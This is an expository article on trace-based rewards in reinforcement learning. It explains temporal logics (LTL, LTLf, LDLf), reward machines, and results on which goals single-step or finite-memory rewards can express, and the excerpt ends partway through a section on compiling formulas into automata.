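# Trace-based rewards in reinforcement learning and their relation to temporal logic and automata

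## Rewards, traces and temporal logic

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by letting it act in an environment and giving it a number, the reward, after each action. The agent learns to maximize the total reward. In the usual set-up, the reward depends only on the latest step, which consists of the state the agent was in, the action it took, and the state that followed. A trace-based reward depends on the whole sequence of states and actions so far, called the trace. Temporal logic provides a notation for properties of such sequences, such as "every request gets an answer". A finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states, can check many of these properties while reading the trace one step at a time. Most of the subject relies on this, because an agent that can observe the automaton's state can often treat the reward as an ordinary one-step reward.

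### Rewards that depend on one step

The standard model of the environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward function r(s, a, s′), and a discount factor γ, usually a little below 1. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent's discounted return is the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, so with γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as the same reward now. An optimal policy has the highest expected return from every starting state.

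"Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A reward with this property is called a single-step reward, or a "Markov reward". Under this assumption, the value of an action equals its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. This is Bellman's equation, which most solution methods apply repeatedly. The assumption also means that some optimal policy depends only on the current state, so the agent needs no memory.

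Many ordinary tasks violate the assumption that reward depends only on the current transition. In *Rewarding Behaviors*, Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove consider a robot that should earn a reward for delivering coffee only if someone asked for it earlier. Suppose the state records only the robot's position and whether it has just handed over a cup. Then a requested delivery and an unrequested one are the same transition (s, a, s′), so a single-step reward function must give them the same reward.

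The words "suppose the state holds" matter here because whether a reward needs the trace depends on the state description as much as on the task. Gaon and Brafman (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards*, likewise say that the reward in their version of the coffee task is non-Markovian if the state records only current requests and deliveries. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues, 2011) gives an example with two states, where a fact p is true only in the second. From the first state, one action reaches the second with probability 0.1 and another with probability 0.5. From the second, the agent can stay or go back. The agent receives a reward only the first time p becomes true. No reward function defined on the two states alone can do this, since it would give the same reward on every visit to the second state, and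 the agent would do best to stay there forever. Adding one bit to the state, recording whether p has already been true, makes the reward Markovian.

Adding the bit by hand is easy when there are only two states. It is less clear what to record for a care robot that must make sure a patient takes a pill exactly once every eight hours, or visit all the rooms of a ward in a given order. Every needless distinction also enlarges the state space that the solution method has to handle. Bacchus and colleagues wanted to write down the behaviour and have an algorithm choose the extra state.

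### Paying for a trace

Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi (2017), in *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)*, define the trace-based reward as a function

R: (S×A)* → ℝ

where the star stands for finite sequences of any length. A finite trace up to the present is a history, and R assigns a number to every possible history. The value of a trace τ adds these numbers up as the trace grows:

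v(τ) = Σ γ^(i−1) R(first i steps of τ)

with i running from 1 to the length of the trace. The value of a policy, v(π), is the average of v(τ) over the traces that the policy produces. The transition probabilities stay Markovian throughout; only the reward reaches back.

There are infinitely many histories, so nobody can write R out as a table. Brafman and colleagues instead give a short list of pairs, each a formula φᵢ and a number rᵢ, and define R of a history as the sum of the rᵢ whose formulas are true of it.

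The definition above gives rewards after every prefix of the trace. The alternative is to wait until the trace is complete and give one reward for each formula that is true of the whole trace. Brafman and colleagues point out that the two schemes have different optimal behaviours.

Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1, without discounting, for each prefix of a ten-step trace that satisfies the formula "every request so far has had a coffee". A request arrives at step 3. If the robot serves it at step 4, the formula fails only for the prefix of length 3, and the robot collects 9. If it waits until step 8, five prefixes fail and it collects 5. A reward given only on completion would be 1 in both cases, so the robot would have no incentive to serve the request sooner. But rewarding every prefix can give the robot an incentive to avoid requests. If none arrives, the formula is true of all ten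 prefixes, so a robot that can stay out of earshot of people collects 10.

The schemes also differ when there are several formulas. For example, the robot might get a reward of 1 for being in the kitchen and 1 for being in the ward. If rewards are given at each prefix, it can collect both by moving between the rooms. If rewards are given only on completion, it can get at most 1, because only its final position counts and it cannot end in both rooms. A formula that was true earlier but is false at the end adds no reward under this scheme.

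Brafman and colleagues express rewards given on completion in the same mathematics by adding an action "stop" and a fact "done". Stopping makes "done" true, and no action is available afterwards. Each reward formula φᵢ becomes "done and φᵢ". They concede that, in practice, the reward comes as a surprise at the very end, so a learning algorithm has little to guide it before then.

Even when rewards are given for prefixes of a trace, small changes of wording change what the agent should do. Bacchus and colleagues list several readings of a goal G. The plain formula G gives a reward at every step where G holds, so the agent has a reason to stay there. "G holds now and never held before" gives a reward once. "G has held at some point" gives a reward at every step from the first success onwards, whatever the agent does next. For a command to bring coffee, "coffee now, and a request at some time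 in the past" rewards coffee all day after one request in the morning. The version that people usually mean also requires that there has been no coffee since the request. The designer can also reward speed by adding up three formulas, with deadlines of one, two and three steps, so that the agent receives r₁ + r₂ + r₃ for service at the first step, r₂ + r₃ at the second and r₃ at the third.

### Labels and temporal operators

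Formulas like these are written in terms of named facts, called propositions. Raw states are poorly suited to this, since a state may be a grid position or a camera image, so a labelling function L translates them into propositions. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) gives it the form L: S×A×S → 2^P, where P is a set of propositions and 2^P is the set of all subsets of P. L maps each transition to the set of propositions true of it. The paper's running example is an office on a grid, with propositions for the coffee machine, the mail, the office, some fragile decorations and four marked locations. Each is true when the agent stands on the corresponding square. A long walk through the grid becomes a sequence of small sets, most of them empty, and the formula depends only on those sets. If P has no proposition for spilling the coffee, no formula over P can penalise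 a spill.

Linear temporal logic, LTL, combines propositions with "and", "or", "not" and four main temporal operators. Here is a trace of four labels, numbered from 0:

{closed}, {closed, request}, {closed}, {coffee}

with "closed" meaning that the kitchen door is closed. The table gives the condition for each operator and its reading on this trace.

| Formula | True at step i when | At step 0 of the trace |
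|---|---|---|
| next φ (○φ or Xφ) | there is a step i+1 and φ is true there | "next request" is true, "next coffee" is false |
| always φ (□φ or Gφ) | φ is true at step i and at every later step | "always closed" is false, because of step 3 |
| eventually φ (◇φ or Fφ) | φ is true at step i or at some later step | "eventually coffee" is true, because of step 3 |
| φ until ψ (φ U ψ) | ψ is true at some step j ≥ i, and φ at every step from i up to but not including j | "closed until coffee" is true |

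The operators can be nested. "Always (request → eventually coffee)" means that every request is served, and it is true here. "(Not coffee) until request" rules out coffee before the first request. It is also true here, but it is false on a trace with no request, even if the robot never touched the coffee. For such cases, logicians use a weak until, which is also true when its first part holds to the end of the trace.

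Bacchus and colleagues reasoned that a reward should depend on what has already happened, so they used past-time versions of these operators, evaluated backwards from the present: "previously", "once", "always in the past" and "since". Much of the later work uses the forward operators and evaluates the formula from the start of the history.

### Finite and infinite traces

The table gives the conditions for finite traces. De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, call this version LTLf. The original LTL has the same formulas but evaluates them on infinite traces, where the same formula can mean something quite different.

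The formula "eventually coffee" is false on a finite trace that ends without coffee. On an infinite trace, no finite prefix can refute it, because the coffee may still come. An open door at any step refutes "always closed" on either kind of trace, but no finite prefix of an infinite trace can confirm it.

Finite and infinite traces differ even more when temporal operators are nested. On an infinite trace, "always eventually p" means that p is true infinitely often, and "eventually always p" means that p is true at every step from some point on. De Giacomo and Vardi show that on a finite trace both formulas mean that p is true at the last step. If rewards are based on evaluating the formula on each history as if the trace ended there, the agent receives the reward for "always eventually coffee" at exactly those steps whose label contains coffee. The reward therefore requires no memory, although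 the formula appears to describe long-run behaviour.

Some formulas are satisfiable on infinite traces but not on finite ones. *Reasoning on LTL on Finite Traces*, by De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali, gives an example which requires that *a* happens eventually, that every *a* has a *b* at the same step or later, that every *b* has an *a* at the same step or later, and that *a* and *b* never happen at the same step. An infinite trace can satisfy this formula by alternating *a* and *b* forever. A finite trace cannot, because the last occurrence of either *a* or *b* would need the other to happen at a later step.

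The errors this causes can be small. The same paper checks whether eighteen standard patterns from DECLARE, a language for modelling business processes, keep their meaning when an endless run of "end" events follows the finite trace. Seventeen do, but the pattern meant to forbid tasks a and b from occurring next to each other does not. Its formula requires something other than b to come right after every a, so on a finite trace it also unintentionally forbids a from being the last task. Using a weak next operator, which is true at the last step by default, fixes this.

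An infinite trace never ends, so a reward cannot be given on completion. A common substitute is the satisfaction probability. *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* defines the value of a policy as the probability that it produces a label sequence from the desired set. Automata for infinite traces also need a different acceptance rule, because a run on an infinite trace has no final state.

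### An automaton as memory

A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) has a finite set of states, a starting state, a set of accepting states, and a transition function that gives the next state from the current state and the next label. It accepts a finite trace if it is in an accepting state when the trace ends.

An automaton with two states, *clear* and *waiting*, is enough for "always (request → eventually coffee)". It starts in *clear*, which is accepting. A request without coffee moves it to *waiting*, coffee moves it back to *clear*, and every other label leaves its state unchanged. After any history, it is in *clear* exactly when no request is outstanding.

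A reward machine is an automaton of this kind that also outputs a reward at each step. With the same two states it can pay for the coffee task from the beginning of the section:

| Machine state | Label | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| clear | request without coffee | waiting | 0 |
| clear | anything else | clear | 0 |
| waiting | coffee | clear | 1 |
| waiting | anything else | waiting | 0 |

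On the labels coffee, request, nothing, coffee, coffee, the machine outputs rewards of 0, 0, 0, 1, 0. The first coffee gets 0 because it came before any request, and the last gets 0 because the robot had already served the only request. A reward of 1 for each prefix that the DFA accepts would give 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. The two rewards need the same memory but encourage different behavior. The machine also treats two requests in a row as one, so a single coffee clears both. A designer who wants one coffee per request needs more states.

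Toro Icarte and colleagues call a machine that outputs numbers a simple reward machine. Their general version outputs a single-step reward function at each step, and applying that function to the environment's transition gives a number. Machines can also have terminal states that end the task. In *Lecture 2*, Alechina and Logan use a machine that gives a reward of 0 until it reaches a terminal state, and then gives, for instance, 1 if the agent has met the specification and −∞ if the agent has violated it.

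The machine's state can serve as the agent's memory because, if two histories leave the machine in the same state, any given continuation earns the same rewards after either. The environment's state already determines the probabilities of what comes next, so the pair (s, u), environment state and machine state, contains everything the agent needs to make a good decision. A robot beside the coffee machine needs to see u as well as s to tell whether to pour a cup, but it then stores only one bit instead of an ever longer history. Treating the pairs as the states of a larger environment, the product MDP, makes the reward depend on a single step again.

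### Origins

Amir Pnueli proposed LTL in 1977 for verifying computer programs. In 1996, Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove used past-time temporal formulas to specify rewards and gave an algorithm that built the enlarged MDP from them. In 2006, Thiébaux and colleagues switched to future-time formulas with a special symbol, "$", meaning "the reward is received now", which suited search methods that construct only the states they visit. Both groups worked on planning, where the transition probabilities are known. In 2013, De Giacomo and Vardi explained that LTLf can express less than automata can (it cannot require a trace to have even length). They introduced LDLf, which adds regular expressions to match the expressive power of automata without increasing the worst-case complexity of the standard reasoning problems. Brafman and colleagues used LDLf to specify rewards in 2017. In *Using Reward Machines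 for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues started from the automaton instead of the formula and considered an agent that has to learn the effects of the transition probabilities from experience. They argued that somebody has to program the reward function anyway, so there is little reason to hide its structure from the learner.

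## What a reward can express: one step, finite memory or the whole trace

An automaton adds states to the environment, so the agent has more to learn. A designer therefore needs to know when a reward without memory is enough and when even a finite automaton is too limited. Both questions have precise answers, at least for finite sets of states, actions and labels.

### Tasks that single-step rewards miss

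Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, asked which tasks a designer can convey through a single-step reward when the environment is finite and known. They considered three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a partial ordering of policies from better to worse, and a partial ordering of traces of some fixed length. Their policies are deterministic and memoryless, so each policy assigns one action to each state, and they compare policies by expected return from the start state. A reward expresses a set of acceptable policies if those policies tie for the highest expected return and every other policy has a lower one. For each kind of task, they found an example that no single-step reward can express.

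The same small example works for all three. The environment has two states and two actions. Write π₁₂ for the policy that takes action 1 in the first state and action 2 in the second. The acceptable policies are π₁₂ and π₂₁, which use each action in exactly one state. Suppose that every action takes the agent to the other state, that the two actions earn x₁ and x₂ in the first state, and that they earn y₁ and y₂ in the second. The return of πᵢⱼ is then (xᵢ + γyⱼ)/(1 − γ²), so

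V(π₁₂) + V(π₂₁) = V(π₁₁) + V(π₂₂).

If the acceptable policies tie for the best return v, the other two returns sum to 2v. Neither can exceed v, so both equal v, and the unacceptable policies are also optimal. Abel and colleagues show that the problem remains when the transition probabilities or the discount factor are changed. They also give a more familiar example, the task "always move in the same direction" on a grid whose states are the coordinates (x, y). Four policies carry it out, and no single-step reward makes those four better than all the rest.

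An optimal policy can take any optimal action in each state, whatever it does in other states. So if every policy has some chance of visiting every state, a single-step reward can single out a set of policies only if the set consists of all the policies that follow some list of allowed actions for each state. A reward of 1 for allowed actions and 0 for all others expresses any such set. A single-step reward cannot express a set such as {π₁₂, π₂₁}, because the choice in one state depends on the choice in another.

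A looser standard lets acceptable policies differ in value as long as each has a higher value than every unacceptable policy. This helps in some cases. The set {π₁₁, π₁₂, π₂₁} fails the strict standard but meets the looser one, since the designer can give more reward for action 1 in both states. The set {π₁₂, π₂₁} fails both because of the equation above.

Abel and colleagues also give a test that decides whether a suitable reward exists and finds one if it does. For each policy, the test computes the expected discounted number of times the policy takes each action in each state. The policy's return is the sum of these numbers multiplied by the unknown rewards, so every requirement on the returns is a linear equation or inequality. A linear program then finds the rewards that maximize the margin ε between acceptable and unacceptable policies. If the largest ε is positive, these rewards are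 suitable, and otherwise no suitable reward exists. The program only has to compare acceptable policies with unacceptable ones that differ from one of them in a single state, because any sequence of one-state improvements from a bad policy to the best one passes through such a neighbour. When the rewards can take any value, the running time is polynomial in the size of the environment and of the task description, although a full ordering of policies can have up to |A|^|S| entries. If the rewards have to be 0 or 1, deciding whether some reward satisfies a list of policy comparisons is NP-hard.

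The paper's experiments applied this test to 200 random sets of acceptable policies per setting, by default with two policies per set, four states, three actions and γ = 0.95. In nearly all settings some sets were inexpressible, and the share that passed fell as the policies within a set became more different, as expected from the pattern described above. With four states and three actions there are 81 policies, and each has 8 neighbours among the other 80, so if all states are reachable, only a tenth of random pairs pass the strict standard. However, random sets are a poor sample of the tasks that people want done, and the researchers warn that the trends may be specific to their environments.

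In a second experiment, an agent learned on a 4 × 3 grid with a goal, a fire and a 0.35 chance of slipping sideways, over 50 runs of 250 episodes. With a reward built by the linear program for two very cautious policies, the agent quickly learned to match one of them. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it did not quite match either policy, because that reward favours somewhat different behaviour.

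The same limit applies to temporal-logic tasks. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (Le, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. The car starts at s₀, where it can idle (action a) or drive to the station s₁ (action b). From the station it can only drive back. If p means arriving at the station, the task in LTL is "(not p) until (p and next always not p)".

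The proof concerns limit-average reward, the long-run mean reward per step. A successful car makes one round trip, perhaps after idling for a while, and then idles forever. One trip does not change the long-run mean, so the car's average is R(s₀, a, s₀), the reward for idling. A car that never leaves s₀ has the same average. So if the successful policies are optimal, the policy of never leaving s₀ is optimal too, although it always fails. No single-step reward avoids this, even if the designer knows every transition.

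The single-step reward still fails with discounting, because at least one of its optimal policies is memoryless, and a memoryless car either never goes to the station or keeps going back.

Le and colleagues fix the example with a reward machine whose three states record no visit, one visit and more than one visit. If the machine gives a reward of 1 for each step spent in the "one visit" state, the highest possible average reward is 1, and only a car that eventually makes exactly one visit achieves it. They extend this method to every LTL formula, under conditions discussed in the comparison of discounted and average reward.

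### Which goals need memory

Adding information to the state, as the algorithm of Bacchus and colleagues does, solves this problem and also handles the earlier examples. In the two-state example, adding the previous action is enough. A reward of 1 whenever the action differs from the previous one gives π₁₂ and π₂₁ a return of γ/(1 − γ), and π₁₁ and π₂₂ a return of 0. On the grid, the state must include the direction of the agent's first move.

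Abel and colleagues had expected this reply and gave two reasons for studying single-step rewards anyway. First, if the reward depends on the history, someone has to decide whether the state should change too. Second, the number of histories grows so fast with their length that learning from them may be infeasible. *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up, resolves the two-state example with a simple procedure for constructing states.

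Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which goals need no memory. The hypothesis in the title, due to Richard Sutton, is that all goals amount to maximizing the expected sum of a reward. Bowling and colleagues describe a goal as a preference between probability distributions over histories, and start with the four classical axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern:

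- Completeness: the goal ranks any two distributions, possibly as equals.
- Transitivity: the ranking contains no cycles.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same third option, at the same odds, does not change which one is better.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

A goal satisfies these axioms exactly when some function u gives each history a number and the goal prefers whichever distribution has the higher average u. It is then easy to find a trace-based reward. For a transition t after a history h, pay the change in u:

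r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h).

Without discounting, these rewards add up to u of the whole history minus u of the empty history. So every goal that satisfies the four axioms has a trace-based reward, but computing that reward may require the entire history.

A fifth axiom removes the need for memory. It requires each transition t to have a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for all distributions A and B over what comes next,

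u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)].

Adding the same first step to the start of two futures may shrink the difference between them but never reverse it. Bowling and colleagues prove that a goal satisfies all five axioms if and only if u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h) for some single-step reward r and a discount γ that can vary by transition.

The two-state task violates the fifth axiom. Action 2 is the better continuation after action 1 in the first state but the worse one after action 2, so no pair of non-negative factors fits both cases. The petrol station example also violates it, because a future with one visit is better than a future with none if the agent has not yet visited, and worse if it has.

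Memory doesn't help with every counterexample. Abel and colleagues give another in which the designer accepts π₂₁ but not π₂₂, although neither policy ever reaches the second state. Both policies produce the same traces, so no trace-based reward can separate them. Bowling and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming that preferences between policies depend only on the histories they produce. This assumption seems reasonable for goals, though not for every way of describing behaviour.

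The first four axioms are also open to dispute. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis must give up goals with incomparable or incommensurable parts. A designer who refuses to rank justice against mercy violates the completeness axiom, even if the reward can depend on more of the history.

### When a finite machine is enough

Suppose a goal does need memory. The next question is whether a finite amount will do. Let Σ be a finite set of labels, and let R give a number to each history over Σ. Call two histories u and v equivalent if

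R(uw) = R(vw) for every continuation w, including the empty one.

Two equivalent histories earn the same reward now, and they still do if the same events follow both, so a machine computing R doesn't need to remember which one occurred. A finite machine that outputs a number at each state can compute R if and only if this equivalence relation has finitely many classes. This is the Myhill–Nerode theorem for regular languages, with numbers in place of "accept" and "reject".

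*From a machine to finitely many classes.* Suppose a machine with n states computes R. If u and v take it to the same state, then for every w, uw and vw also take it to the same state and produce the same output. So u and v are equivalent, and there are at most n classes.

If there are finitely many classes, they can serve as the states of a finite machine that computes R. The machine starts in the class of the empty history, and label a takes it from [u], the class of u, to [ua]. This transition does not depend on which member of the class we pick: if u and v are equivalent, then so are ua and va, because continuing ua with w is the same as continuing u with aw. After reading u, the machine is in state [u] and outputs R(u), which is the same for all members of the class.

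The first proof also shows that no machine of this kind can have fewer states than there are classes. Machines that assign rewards to transitions can be a little smaller. The coffee machine in the previous section has two states, but its reward has three classes, because "just rewarded" and "clear, not just rewarded" differ in the current reward. For machines that assign rewards to transitions, the relation should ignore the empty continuation, which leaves two classes in this example.

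According to Toro Icarte and colleagues, a reward machine can express a reward if the reward depends on the history only through which of a finite set of regular expressions the history matches. Over a finite alphabet, this condition agrees with the one based on the equivalence relation. If a finite machine computes R, then R takes finitely many values, and the histories that earn any given value form a regular language. Conversely, a designer can build one automaton for each regular expression, run them in parallel and determine the reward from their joint state. The equivalence relation has the advantage of giving the exact number of states needed and a way to prove that no finite machine exists.

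They also say that a reward machine cannot express rewards that depend on how often the agent has reached a state. This is true if the reward equals the count, because a finite machine has only finitely many outputs. But a reward machine can reward every second visit, which also depends on the number of visits.

#### Paying on every second visit

A machine with two states, *even* and *odd*, changes state at each visit and gives a reward of 1 when it returns to *even*. LDLf can describe the rewarded histories with a regular expression: one or more repetitions of "any steps without a visit, a visit, any steps without a visit, a visit".

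LTLf cannot express this property. Let vⁿ be a trace of n steps, each of which is a visit. The truth value of any LTLf formula on vⁿ stops changing once n is large enough. This holds for propositions, and "and", "or" and "not" preserve it. "Next φ" has the same value on vⁿ as φ has on vⁿ⁻¹, so it settles one step later than φ. "φ until ψ" is true on vⁿ if ψ is true there, or if φ is true there and "φ until ψ" is true on vⁿ⁻¹. Once φ and ψ have settled, "φ until ψ" therefore stays true if ψ is true, stays false if both are false, and otherwise keeps its previous value.

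Along these traces, the reward for every second visit alternates between 0 and 1, starting at 0, and never settles on one value. So no LTLf formula describes it, and neither does any finite list of formulas with a number attached to each. The same argument, applied backwards from the end of the trace, also works for the past-time operators.

#### Paying when pick-ups equal deliveries

Suppose a robot earns 1 whenever it has delivered exactly as many parcels as it has picked up. If it has only picked up parcels so far, m deliveries bring the reward to 1 only when it has made exactly m pick-ups. Histories with different numbers of pick-ups therefore belong to different classes. Since there are infinitely many of these classes, no finite-state machine can compute the reward, but a machine with a counter can.

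The environment may make the counter unnecessary. If the robot can carry at most five parcels and cannot deliver a parcel it doesn't have, the difference between pickups and deliveries is always between 0 and 5, and six states are enough to track it. The proof of impossibility relies on histories with arbitrarily many undelivered parcels, which this robot cannot produce.

#### Paying within a fixed horizon

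If a task ends after H steps, there are only finitely many histories, so a finite machine can always compute the reward: it can have a separate state for each history. With k possible observations per step, the number of histories of length at most H is

1 + k + k² + … + k^H = (k^(H+1) − 1)/(k − 1).

With four possible observations per step, there are 1,398,101 histories of up to 10 steps and about 1.5 trillion of up to 20. A proof that a machine exists is therefore of little use here, and the number of classes matters much more. For the parcel reward without a carrying limit, the four observations are a pick-up, a delivery, both and neither. Over 10 steps, the machine only has to track the number of steps taken and the current difference between pick-ups and deliveries, which together have at most 121 combinations.

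#### How the notations compare

These cases rank the notations by expressive power. In the table, the set of labels is finite, and a designer can attach a number to each formula and add up the numbers of the formulas that are true.

| Notation | Rewards it can express | A reward it cannot express |
|---|---|---|
| Single-step reward on labels | those that depend on the latest label | coffee only after a request |
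| LTLf formulas with numbers | some of those with finitely many classes | every second visit |
| LDLf formulas with numbers | all those with finitely many classes | pick-ups equal deliveries |
| Reward machine that reads labels | the same as LDLf | pick-ups equal deliveries |
| Any trace-based reward | every function of the history | being *able* to return to the start |

LDLf and reward machines are equally expressive because each translates into the other. For every reward value that a machine can output, some LDLf formula describes the histories that produce it. Conversely, each LDLf formula has an automaton, and a single machine can run all the automata together. The general reward machines of Toro Icarte and colleagues can also base rewards on details of a transition that the labels leave out.

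### Paying a score in instalments

So far R has been the payment at each step. Often a designer starts instead with a score F for the whole episode, and can choose how to pay it. One option is to pay F(u) once, at the end. The other is to pay the change at every step,

F(ua) − F(u),

when label a follows history u. This is the reward that Bowling and colleagues derived from a utility function. Without discounting, all the terms except the first and last cancel, so the total is F of the complete trace minus F of the empty one. If F of the empty trace is 0, both options pay the same total.

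A reward given at the end of a trace and the same total given step by step can need very different amounts of memory. Let F be the number of visits to a room. To give F at the end, a machine must be able to output 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on without limit, so no finite machine can give this reward. The change in F at each step is 1 on a visit and 0 otherwise, so a machine with one state can output it.

The relation that matters for instalments is a weaker one. Call u and v equivalent *for instalments* if F(uw) − F(vw) is the same number for every w. Setting w to the empty continuation shows that this number is F(u) − F(v), so the condition amounts to

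F(uw) − F(u) = F(vw) − F(v) for every w.

Two histories are equivalent if every continuation adds the same amount to both scores, even if their scores so far differ. A finite machine can give step-by-step rewards that add up to F exactly when there are finitely many equivalence classes, and the smallest such machine has one state per class. If two histories lead a machine to the same state, it gives the same later rewards after both, so they are equivalent. Conversely, the classes can again serve as states, with the machine moving from [u] to [ua] when it reads a and giving the reward F(ua) − F(u). Neither the next state nor the reward depends on the choice of u within its class.

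Histories equivalent under the stricter relation are also equivalent for instalments, so instalments never need more classes. If there is only one class, the amount each label adds does not depend on the past, and F is the sum of a single-step reward over the trace.

Some scores need infinitely many classes even when the reward is given in instalments. Let F be 1 if the number of pick-ups equals the number of deliveries and 0 otherwise. The changes in F are always −1, 0 or 1, but after m pick-ups, exactly m deliveries are needed to raise the score, so each m needs its own class.

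Research on speech recognition had already produced almost the same relation. In *Finite-State Transducers in Language and Speech Processing*, Mohri (1997) studied deterministic machines that read a string and add up weights, such as negative logarithms of probabilities. If S(x) is the total weight a machine gives to a string x, he calls two strings u and v equivalent when uw and vw are accepted for the same continuations w, and S(uw) − S(vw) is the same for all of those continuations. He proves that any such machine computing S needs at least as many states as there are equivalence classes, and that some machine has exactly that many.

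Mohri's theorem assumes that some finite machine computes S. In *Myhill-Nerode Relation for Sequentiable Structures*, Gerdjikov and Mihov (2017) prove the converse, that a function with n classes has a machine with n states, for a family of outputs that includes non-negative numbers under addition. These machines can add a final weight when the string ends. This adds no expressive power if F is defined for every history and rewards can be negative, because the designer can spread the changes in the final weight over the individual steps.

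Discounting removes much of the benefit. If the discounted rewards are to sum to a discounted final reward whenever the episode ends, the reward at each step has to be γF(ua) − F(u). For a visit count that has reached n, this is γ(n + 1) − n on a visit and (γ − 1)n otherwise, so the machine still has to store n. A designer can instead give a reward of 1 per visit, but that changes the goal, because early visits then count for more than late ones.

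### Risk and averages

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, study three families of goals that single-step rewards mostly cannot express. They require a reward to rank all policies correctly, not only put the best one on top, because learning methods rarely find the best policy in a complicated environment, so the ranking of the others matters too.

One family of objectives concerns risk. Many people would prefer a policy that always returns 5 to one that returns 11 or 0 with equal probability, even though the second has a higher average. Economists model this preference by applying a concave function f to the return G and maximizing the average of f(G). With the square root, the safe policy scores 2.24 and the gamble 1.66. Skalse and Abate prove that single-step rewards cannot express this kind of objective. If γ is at least 0.5 and two single-step rewards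 rank all infinite traces in the same order, then one return is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. That excludes every curved f, including the standard exponential, logarithmic, quadratic and power functions. An exception may exist in an environment that allows few traces, but the reward would be tailored to that environment.

A trace-based reward recovers these goals, since f(G) is just another score for a trace and the designer can pay it in instalments. Let Gₜ be the discounted return over the first t steps, and pay

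γ^(−t)[f(Gₜ₊₁) − f(Gₜ)]

at step t, counting from 0. The learner's own discount γ^t cancels the factor in front, and the total is f(G) − f(0). The logarithm needs some care, because it has no value at 0. The real cost is memory: the machine must know the return so far and, with discounting, the time. In a short task with a few possible rewards, it can do this with finitely many states. In an endless task, the return so far can usually take infinitely many values.

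Other attitudes to risk are not averages over traces, such as a goal that subtracts λ times the variance of the return from its mean. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses another 0 or 1. If λ is above 2, the best policy is to choose the opposite of what chance gave, so that the total is always 1. They attribute the failure of single-step rewards here to the fifth axiom, and say that adding to the state overcomes it. This works for the best policy, since a reward for choosing the opposite needs only one bit of memory.

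It does not give the whole ranking of policies. With λ above 2, the goal ranks a certain return of 1 above a certain return of 0, but it ranks an even gamble between them below both, because the gamble's value, ½ − λ/4, is negative. This ranking violates independence, and no trace-based reward can reproduce it, because under any such reward the value of a gamble lies between the values of its two outcomes.

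Multi-objective goals, another of Skalse and Abate's families, have the same problem when they compare averages. Suppose a designer wants to maximize the smaller of two average returns. One policy yields 1 and 0, another yields 0 and 1, and a coin flip between them averages ½ and ½. The coin flip is better than either policy under this goal, but no trace-based reward can rank it above both. A trace-based reward can equal the smaller of the two returns *within each trace*, but that is a different goal, and the coin flip scores 0 on it. Skalse and Abate show that a single-step reward can express a multi-objective goal only when the goal amounts to a weighted sum of the objectives. Limits on average cost also violate independence. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, mixing an option that exceeds the limit with a low-cost one brings the average cost within the limit, which reverses the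 preference.

### What could have happened

The remaining family in Skalse and Abate's paper is modal tasks, which depend on what the agent could do as well as what it does. Their example is the instruction "you should always be *able* to return to the start state". The agent can follow it without ever returning, as long as it avoids states from which it couldn't return. They define a modal reward as a function of the state, the action and the environment's whole transition function.

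They prove that for any one environment, some single-step reward ranks the policies exactly as the modal reward does. For example, if the agent must always be able to return to the start, the designer can work out which states allow this and penalize the others. But if the modal reward actually depends on the transition function, no single-step reward works in every environment.

Giving the reward memory of the trace does not change this. Suppose two buildings each have a left room and a right room. In the first building, the door of the right room locks behind the agent, and in the second, the door of the left room does. One policy enters the left room and stays there, and another does the same on the right. Each policy produces the same trace in both buildings, so any trace-based reward must rank the two policies in the same order in both, but the instruction requires opposite orders.

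LTL has the same limit, because its formulas describe only what does happen along a trace. Skalse and Abate note that computation tree logic, which can refer to the different ways events might continue, can express many modal statements.

How serious this is depends on what the designer knows. If the designer has a proposition for "the start is reachable from here", the instruction becomes an ordinary single-step penalty, but somebody has to compute that proposition from the transition function. Skalse and Abate consider this laborious and contrary to the purpose of reinforcement learning, which is meant for environments whose dynamics are unknown. They also argue that modal instructions are useful because simulators are imperfect. An agent that has learned to avoid states from which it could quickly reach danger has some margin for error when the real world differs from its training, which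 an agent that has learned only to avoid danger itself may lack.

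## Compiling finite-trace formulas into reward automata

LDLf formulas paired with numerical rewards can express every reward that a finite machine can compute. *LTLf/LDLf Non-Markovian Rewards* (Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi, 2018) shows how to build the machine from the formulas. The designer supplies the formulas φᵢ and their rewards rᵢ. A mechanical procedure then converts each formula into a nondeterministic automaton and then a deterministic one, and adds the state of each deterministic automaton to the state of the environment. But the automata can be very large, and a designer can easily write a formula that rewards something unintended.

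### Writing the formula

Suppose a robot on a grid should receive 1 at its first visit to the office after picking up coffee. With c for a step onto the coffee square and o for a step into the office, the LDLf formula is

⟨(¬c)*; c; (¬o)*; o⟩end

The regular expression in angle brackets describes any number of steps without coffee, then a step with coffee, then any number of steps outside the office, then a step into the office. After that, the trace must end.

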